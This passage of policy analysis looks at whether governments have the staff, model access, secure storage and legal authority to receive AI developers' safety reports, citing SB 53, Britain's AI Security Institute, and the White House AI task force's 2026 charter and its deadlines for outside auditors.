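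Governments compete with developers for the few people who can read these reports well. By the time Carnegie published its study of SB 53, one member of the writing group had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under that law. Another member had joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers had joined OpenAI.

A friendly government can supply some of the missing capacity, but only if it has access to the models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times in October, relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed itself. While the request stood, it discouraged early testing by the better-funded of the two institutes.

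Outsiders are least able to judge how securely governments store reports. The agreements with developers permit classified testing, and the June executive order promises protection against hackers and insiders. The proposed reporting act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write procedures for protecting sensitive reports. None of these provisions shows how well an agency has handled information so far. A government could let an independent inspector examine its storage and publish only the conclusion, as developers can do with the security of their model weights.

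Some government bodies have more authority to act than others. The Commerce Department restricted two models in a day under export law, without relying on a reporting statute. The White House's AI task force has demanded reports from every AI company but has named no penalty for withholding them. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. It has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

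On December 3, the Trump AI task force's leaders and the AI companies set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord. One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The contracts should show whether the auditors may give their findings directly to the government.
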